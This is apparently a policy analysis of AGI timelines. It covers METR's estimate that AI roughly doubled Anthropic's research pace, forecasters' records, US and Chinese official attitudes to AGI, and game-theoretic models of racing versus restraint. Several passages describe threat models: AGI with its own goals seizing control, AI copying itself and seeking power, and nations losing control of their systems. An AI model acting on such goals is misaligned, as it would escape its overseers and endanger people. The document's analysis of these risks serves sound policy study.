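The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its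 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. AI improves through both greater training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If algorithms previously supplied half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast, because compute would still contribute only half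 of the old pace and algorithms would need to contribute one and a half times that pace.

Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of progress would then take nine times the labour, or four to nine times once she allows for uncertainty. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

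Cotra argues that if this acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. But someone who doubts that researchers are working ten times faster could use the same arithmetic to argue that AI has not doubled the pace.

There are other reasons for caution. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, and that some of the apparent acceleration is only its scores catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the acceleration is real, but accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Including unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting change.

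Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and faster progress at one company would not show that the whole industry is progressing faster.

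Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach this threshold, while Cotra believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

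### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project's public forecasting exercise for 2025 drew 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
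| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks and less well on real-world effects. Revenue was almost twice what they expected. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting about 2 per cent when the result was about 0.6 per cent.

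Individual forecasters have made errors in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly strong arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon at 50 per cent success by August 2025. GPT-5 fell far short of that. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

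Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. If the working week that METR reported in November is a 50 per cent horizon, it is near the top of her original range.

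Forecasters have moved their dates for AGI both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks well-known forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and the Metaculus community. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

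Such reversals are reasonable when the evidence changes, but they suggest that forecasters react strongly to the latest models. A government that committed to a policy during one of these swings might regret it a year later.

*AI 2027* is still difficult to score. Its scenario had AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence arriving around the end of that year. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz judges to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is far behind it. He compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on what AI achieves in their employees' everyday work. At 80 per cent success, the scenario's time horizon was more than 100 times longer than either company's.

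### Why good benchmark forecasts do not settle the date

In the 2025 exercise, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their good record on benchmarks is not evidence for the earlier date. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide to ordinary work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away.

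METR's researchers warn that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's daily job. Their tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a computer cannot score. The task times are also closer to those of a new recruit than to those of someone who knows the project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how often people share the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce.

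Tests of less tidy work support these warnings. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index.

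Naam found a similar gap when he estimated time horizons from the index scores of the models that OpenAI and Google use. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Critics have suggested that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. That would matter a great deal at this success rate, because even a perfect worker would complete only 80 per cent of the requests if a fifth were impossible. Naam's data also include little from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the others. His figures are good evidence that test results exaggerate what AI can do at work, but weaker evidence of the size of the gap.

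Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgement. Developers train AI by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics but hard when success is vague or takes years to confirm. The early dates are plausible if the skill carries over, or if AI can speed up research without much judgement. If the skill does not carry over, AI could master nearly every benchmark and still be unable to replace people in many professions. The expert panel seems to assume this, since its median date for AGI is much later.

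Several of the forecasting methods use METR's data, so a flaw in those data would affect all of them. A government should therefore not average the forecasts as if they were independent. The trends are more useful for planning a year or so ahead, particularly for skills whose results can be checked, such as finding flaws in software. The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that a government should prepare for faster progress in such areas than forecasters expect.

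A few companies hold most of the evidence that could narrow the range of forecast dates, including the performance of unreleased models and the amount of research that AI already does without help. Mowshowitz urges the US Congress to demand Anthropic's unredacted evidence. The US government could compel American companies to share such records, but China would have to rely on what they publish or what its spies obtain, so the two governments might reach very different conclusions about how close AGI is.

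## Whether Washington and Beijing expect AGI

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published a date by which it expects AGI, so outsiders have to infer official beliefs from strategies, budgets, institutions and speeches. In both countries, AI companies talk about AGI with more conviction than their governments do.

### American policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of President Joe Biden's administration grew increasingly worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to an article in The Wire China, a wish to reach AGI before China was reportedly one motive for the administration's limits on exports of advanced chips.

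In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created to advise it, made a similar argument and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to offer AI companies multiyear contracts and the Pentagon to give the project priority for scarce supplies.

The closest federal programme is probably the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. His order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), told the Department of Energy to identify computing resources, data and AI models for the mission. Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, but the mission's goal was to speed up scientific research with AI, which it could do without anyone building AGI.

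The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. Panellists doubted that a traditional "Manhattan Project" was the right model for AI, and several thought that federal work on AI dealt mostly with today's systems. The federation concluded that the government still had no robust contingency plans for more dangerous systems. A government that firmly expected AGI within a few years would presumably have made such plans, though it might have kept them secret.

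The Trump administration constantly describes AI as a race but seldom mentions AGI. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, notes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised overwhelming economic and military advantages to whichever country dominated AI. Kahl considers this picture of a race misleading because the United States and China are not following the same path. A country could dominate AI in the plan's sense by selling the best chips and software, even if AGI never arrived. The Wire China describes Trump's team as more sceptical about AGI than Biden's, and more interested in keeping American technology in the lead worldwide.

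In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. It orders the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The memorandum does require the AI that security agencies use to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. This requirement overlaps with the fear of losing control to a machine, but the same passage deals at least as much with the risk that a supplier might disable or alter a system the armed forces depend on.

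An executive order from the same month asks companies to give federal agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also provides for a coordinated search for software vulnerabilities. AI can already find such vulnerabilities, so officials could support these measures whether or not they expected AGI.

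### From "hoax" to task force

On 14 September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he also compared such fears to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects.

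Less than three weeks later he created the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), as well as the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

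This was a fairly small change in Trump's position, though it looks like a reversal. He had denied that AI would take over the world, but not that it would become extremely powerful. The task force's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in a technology that, in Trump's words, "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". "Super Intelligence" in the group's title is only his new name for AI. A leader who expects huge gains from AI and dismisses the danger has good reason to develop it quickly and little reason to accept limits on it.

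At least one member of the task force seems to think far more is at stake. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who recalls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China. Sheehan finds that nuclear security specialists have trouble believing this.

AI spending is better evidence of what companies expect than of what the US government expects. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Some of their executives expect AGI, but the companies also hope to profit from AI that falls well short of it.

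### Chinese documents

Opinion on China is more divided. In an August 2026 report, CNAS considered four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. It describes China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four, and thinks AGI might never become the country's main goal in AI.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes much further and argues that AGI is already a top priority for the Communist Party. Its case starts with the 2017 national AI plan, whose research goals included mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence." In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, that AI was a strategic lever for taking the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in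 AI.

Local governments have been more explicit. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In 2023 the city promised shared computing power, open training data and support for "exploring new paths toward AGI". The province of Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and some winners of a competition there could receive millions in subsidies if they set up locally.

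These local programmes are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI. The evidence about national leaders is weaker, because much of it depends on interpretation. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 and treats his 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar writing for China-US Focus, says China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

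There are exceptions, but their language is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called on officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is the usual Chinese term for AGI but can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. Translating it as "AGI" makes the Politburo seem more ambitious than translating it as "general-purpose AI".

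China's biggest AI policy of recent years, according to Sheehan, is "AI+", a programme to spread the use of AI through manufacturing, science and other fields. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed instructions that set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets with AI far less capable than AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers wanted a powerful general-purpose technology and that AGI was not their goal.

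Chinese authorities have also considered that people might lose control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee released in September 2024, warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Brakel (2024) reported in *Panda vs. Eagle* that Xi had put AI risk "front and centre" at a party meeting that July. A month earlier, Xi had written a letter praising the work of Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who has warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity.

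Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute for general AI, and Yin Hejun, the science minister, were among the leading opponents of restraint within the Chinese government, according to an *Economist* report that Brakel cites. Zhu's position suggests that officials who take AGI seriously may be the least willing to slow down.

Chinese officials often say AI must be "controllable", but they are not always referring to the risk of AI escaping human control. In his 2025 speech Xi called for "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software, a standard phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. In other contexts "controllable" can refer to the party's control over what AI tells people.

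### Chinese companies

Several Chinese companies openly aim for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The founder of DeepSeek told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson describes. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, believes Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers realise, though he calls himself an outlier. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American companies' work on the hard problems of safety and security.

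Chinese researchers were working on AGI before ChatGPT made it a popular subject. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese papers published between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET judged that China was sincere in claiming to be working towards it.

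Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes Chinese government support for AI in robots and drones, both as a business and as a path to AGI.

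This difference could mislead both governments. American analysts who judge China's ambition by the size of its data centres might overlook a programme based on robots. Chinese officials who expect AGI to need years of physical experience might dismiss American warnings of a sudden advance in software. Qian suspects that each country's idea of AGI reflects what it already has, since the United States has plenty of chips and China has a strong robotics industry.

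### Is China racing?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating US-China race to AGI powerful but misleading. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as racing. Chinese local governments and companies clearly want AGI, and Xi clearly wants to beat the United States at AI. But if racing means speeding up AI development mainly to reach AGI before a rival, there is little public evidence that fear of America getting there first has led China's leaders to put AGI ahead of the wider use of AI.

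Xi's behaviour also suggests that he does not take American companies' AGI forecasts seriously. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why the American lead had not destabilised relations more. Krejsa reasoned that if Xi took the forecasts seriously, he should find even a slight American lead nearly intolerable.

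Xi may not believe the forecasts, or he may believe them but expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to about two or three months. If Xi trusts that estimate, he might stay calm about AGI even if he thinks it is close.

China's emphasis on adoption is also hard to interpret because the country is short of advanced chips. A government that doubted AGI would concentrate on spreading existing AI, but so might one that badly wanted AGI but lacked the computing power. An essay in American Affairs warns Americans against assuming that China has merely settled for second best, and suggests that the country's focus on applications may be a sincere bet. Beijing's use of a large new supply of chips would be a better test. If officials directed most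 of them to training ever larger models rather than serving factories and hospitals, the claim that China is not racing would be much harder to defend.

By the same standard, the US government is not clearly racing to AGI either. It often says it wants to lead in AI, but its main national security directive on AI never mentions AGI. Several of the largest US companies are racing to AGI, however, and the government has done little to restrain them, so an observer in Beijing might see no practical difference between their race and a government one.

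### How each capital reads the chip controls

The Biden administration first imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer traces them partly to officials with a background in AI policy, including Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford. But key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT appeared that November. The fear of losing a race to AGI therefore explains the later rules better than the original ones.

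The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, traces them to two sources. One was the idea that governments could make AI safer by restricting the computing power used to build it. The other was a growing interest in "choke points", technologies that a rival needs but cannot easily make. Early work on restricting computing power concerned the misuse of AI by anyone, but by 2022 the main target was China.

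Many people in Washington regard the chip export controls as a way to protect a lead in AI. In Beijing, the controls can look like an attempt to hold back the whole economy, since the chips needed to train an advanced model can also run ordinary services for banks and hospitals. Chinese leaders could resent the controls without believing in AGI. By May 2025 China had retaliated by banning exports of some critical minerals, and Xi's call for "autonomous and controllable" technology suggests he expects the pressure to last.

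The controls might also persuade Beijing that AGI is coming. A Chinese analyst could reasonably suspect that the United States would disrupt its own chip industry only if it expected something extraordinary from AI. If the analyst's superiors agreed, they would have a reason to try harder to build AGI, even though the controls were meant to slow China down.

American policy under Trump has been too inconsistent to show clearly whether Washington expects AGI. In April 2025 his administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules. He later agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) cites a warning from its analysts Janet Egan and James Sanders that these sales threaten a key American advantage. If Trump thought AGI would soon decide which country dominated the world,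 he would be unlikely to let China buy the chips to build it. The sales make more sense if he sees AI chiefly as a business or wants to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

### When only one government expects AGI

Suppose Washington expected AGI within five years, while Beijing thought it was 30 years away. Washington might propose that neither country train models above a certain size, to protect both from a danger it considered close. Chinese officials would think the limit stopped their companies from catching up for the sake of a danger they considered distant. After years of American export controls, they would have good reason to suspect that safety was a pretext.

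If Beijing were the more worried side, Washington could be just as suspicious of its offers. Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He was not talking about a Chinese proposal, but he would probably trust one even less.

One side's rush to build AGI can also convince the other that AGI is coming. A government that didn't expect AGI might see its rival's companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars and wonder whether they knew something it didn't. It couldn't easily find out, so speeding up might seem safer than waiting. Its rival would then see the new effort as proof that they were in a race.

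Analysts' interpretations may be partly right, but they could lead officials on both sides who rely on them to overestimate their rival's commitment to AGI. Lu describes American policy as a long-standing strategy for leadership in AGI, and counts an executive order from Trump's first term as part of it, though the order was about AI in general. The Jamestown Foundation finds AGI ambitions in Chinese speeches that do not mention AGI.

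A common argument in the United States depends on these judgements. As Thompson sets it out, America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but it can't do so unless China does, and China won't. If Chinese companies are mainly fast followers, however, slower progress in America would leave them with less to copy, so China might slow down too. The effect could be brief, because with a gap of only two or three months, Chinese companies would soon catch up and have to decide whether to push ahead by themselves.

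Discussing forecasts directly would be an easy way to reduce these misunderstandings. CNAS recommends that the United States raise the possible arrival of AGI in its diplomatic channels with China. It also recommends preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and holding an exercise to work out when and how to stop China from developing AGI. A Chinese official who read all three recommendations might doubt that the United States was sincere about the talks.

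## How shared danger can make restraint pay

A government that expects AGI might decide that holding back is in its own interest, if it thought a race would endanger every country in it, including the winner. This is the main argument that AGI could bring rivals to an agreement. It requires the United States and China each to believe that a rush to AGI would threaten its own people and that the other believes the same, but it does not require them to like each other.

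Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, defend this argument against people who think their country should try to get AGI first. They count a system as AGI only if it matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field and pursues complex goals on its own over long periods. They also grant most of their opponents' assumptions, so that the argument does not depend on AGI being distant or weak.

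### The case for racing

A country that races to build AGI avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals' developers. Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI could be built soon, and that a country that controls it when its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage. They also assume that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or probably will race.

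They also argue that the sooner AGI arrives the better, because it might cure diseases and make countries much richer, and that researchers may need more capable models before they can learn how to make such models safe. Once AI can speed up AI research, they add, a small lead might quickly become a large one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 by holding back.

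### Dangers that remain after winning

The case against racing starts with the many ways AGI could cause a catastrophe, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as killing at least 100 million people or doing comparable harm. AGI with goals of its own might take over. A small group might use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a rival might go to war to stop AGI from being completed. Rapid changes might overwhelm one institution after another until society broke down. People might also hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lost control, even if no single system disobeyed.

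Alignment, the technical work of making AI act as its designers or users intend, would prevent only a takeover by a disobedient AGI, though supporters of racing tend to rely on it. Preventing the other catastrophes would also take laws, treaties and new institutions, which governments cannot produce as fast as developers produce software. Racing makes this work harder because developers keep secrets for fear that rivals will copy them, which leaves the public without the information it needs for debate.

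AI might also raise the risk of nuclear war. It might help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. It might also shorten the time leaders have to decide whether an attack is under way. Either change would be dangerous at any pace, but in a race the two governments would have less time to agree on precautions and more reason to suspect each other.

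If a government put the chance of each of the five catastrophes at 4 per cent, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rules out one has little reason to rule out the rest. They accept that some risks may offset each other, since an AGI that is unlikely to rebel may be more useful to a dictator.

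For a government deciding whether to race, however, the total risk matters less than how much racing adds to it. If slow development carried a 16 per cent risk and a race carried 18 per cent, holding back would reduce the risk only slightly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need to show that speed itself adds a lot of danger.

Their best evidence comes from how safety research works. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their AI is less capable than the most capable AI they know how to handle. Tests can show developers that they are near this limit, but this helps only if they can then stop, and a developer in a race may feel unable to. A race that doubles the pace of development also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

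Winning might also bring less than supporters of racing expect. A country may need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead is hard to keep because catching up is usually easier than pushing ahead and a rival can steal a finished model. On a five-level security scale, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three, while stopping the most determined state hackers would take level five. Rapid self-improvement by AI could produce a larger lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, in which case no country would have won.

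### How much confidence restraint requires

In the original prisoner's dilemma, a country always does better by racing. Now suppose each country's payoff when both hold back rises from 3 to 5, because they avoid a disaster and share the benefits of safer AI, while the other payoffs stay the same. The game becomes an assurance game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

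Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A country that also holds back gets 5 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it can expect 5*p*. A country that races gets 4 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, so it can expect 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2. Holding back is better when 5*p* is greater than 2*p* + 2, so *p* must be above two thirds. A government that put the chance at 80 per cent could expect 4 points from holding back and 3.6 from racing. At 50 per cent it could expect 2.5 from holding back and 3 from racing.

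Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs at several steps in their argument. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each step.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
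| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never, though the choices are equal if the rival is certain to hold back |
| Cooperation and deterrence make mutual restraint more valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | When *p* is above one third |

If a mutual race becomes more dangerous, the countries remain in a prisoner's dilemma with a worse result, because each still prefers 4 to 3 and 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy when the payoff for racing alone drops to 3. But a cautious government would still race, because it would lose nothing by racing if the rival held back and would protect itself if the rival raced.

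The game changes only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5, and this step is the easiest to criticise. It assumes that the countries can make cooperation work, which is a large part of what the argument is meant to establish. But a similar result is possible without raising that payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone only because they doubt that the winner would dominate. They could also have lowered it because a country that races alone may lose control of its own AGI. If this risk reduced the payoff for racing alone to 2 and mutual restraint stayed at 3, holding back would be better whenever *p* was above one half.

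Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers show only the order in which a country would rank the outcomes, so none of these fractions is an estimate of how much confidence Washington or Beijing would need. The thresholds of one third and two thirds come from games in which the outcomes are ranked in the same order, so even two governments with identical rankings might need very different amounts of reassurance.

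Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in all these games, meaning neither country can gain by changing course alone. If its rival races, a country gets 1 or 2 points by racing too and 0 by holding back. Shared danger can therefore make an agreement worth having, but it may not be enough to bring one about.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They point out that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, so holding back might still be the better choice. But they consider such certainty unrealistic, because each country's behaviour affects the other's, and a country that races may convince its rival that it has no choice but to race as well. Writing in 2025, they thought no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced models and developers were still giving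 many models away.

### Weighing the harm against the head start

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum choose their payoffs by judgement, whereas Abraham and colleagues calculate theirs from four quantities, which makes it easier to see what would have to change for restraint to be worthwhile.

In the model, two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less effort spent on reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance drops below 0.5, to *x*. If at least one speeds up, both suffer a harm *c*.

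A country that speeds up alone gains a head start worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this is greater than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of coming first and can expect 6. If only one races, its chance of coming first rises to 75 per cent, a head start worth 0.25 × 8, or 2. With a harm of 1, the country that races alone can expect 7, so it is tempted to race. With a harm of 3, it can expect only 5 and does better to hold back as long as its rival does.

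With these payoffs, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will too is greater than the value of the head start divided by the harm. With a head start worth 2 and a harm of 3, the threshold is two thirds, as in the earlier example. Raising the harm to 20 lowers the threshold to 10 per cent.

The threshold never reaches zero, however great the harm, because in this model one racer is enough to cause all of it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that future models could make the danger greater when both countries race. If the second racer added more harm than the head start was worth, each country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing. One careless developer might be enough to release a dangerous system. But if accidents happen mainly because competitors push each other to cut corners, two racers could be much more dangerous than one.

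#### Whether a nearer AGI helps

Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds. In each round, the countries choose their pace again, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving and ending the game. Until it arrives, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the less these earnings matter compared with the head start and the harm.

A short timeline can therefore either weaken or support restraint, because expecting AGI soon strengthens whichever motive is already stronger. With the numbers above and a harm of 1, the head start is worth 1 more than the harm. To keep both countries at the slower pace, holding back together must then earn each of them at least 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI than racing alone would if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, and at least 1 more if the chance is 50 per cent. With a harm of 3, the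 harm is greater than the head start by 1. Restraint can then survive even if racing alone earns up to 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI when the chance is 10 per cent, and up to 1 more when it is 50 per cent.

When the choice repeats, each country can also promise to hold back until the other races, and threaten to race for good after that. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, this can work as long as both countries earn more from ordinary AI when both hold back than when both race. That condition is doubtful, because releasing better models quickly helps AI companies win customers. The threat also fails if a country cannot tell when its rival has started to race, and finding out may be costly.

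#### Knowing that the other side knows

Fearing the same harm may not be enough to make both governments hold back. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries will keep having reasons to speed up until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows about the danger, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on.

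Suppose both governments in the example above put the harm at 3, but each believes the other puts it at only 1. A government that sees so little danger always does better by racing, so each expects its rival to race and decides to race too. Their mistake about each other leads them into a race that neither wants. Talks about the risks could prevent this, even if they produced no promises, as long as each side believed what the other said.

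A RAND exercise gives some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised a pretend national security adviser during an AGI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Real officials might be more careful because their advice would have real consequences, but they would face the same uncertainty about the value of coming first.

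#### A model that begins with sabotage

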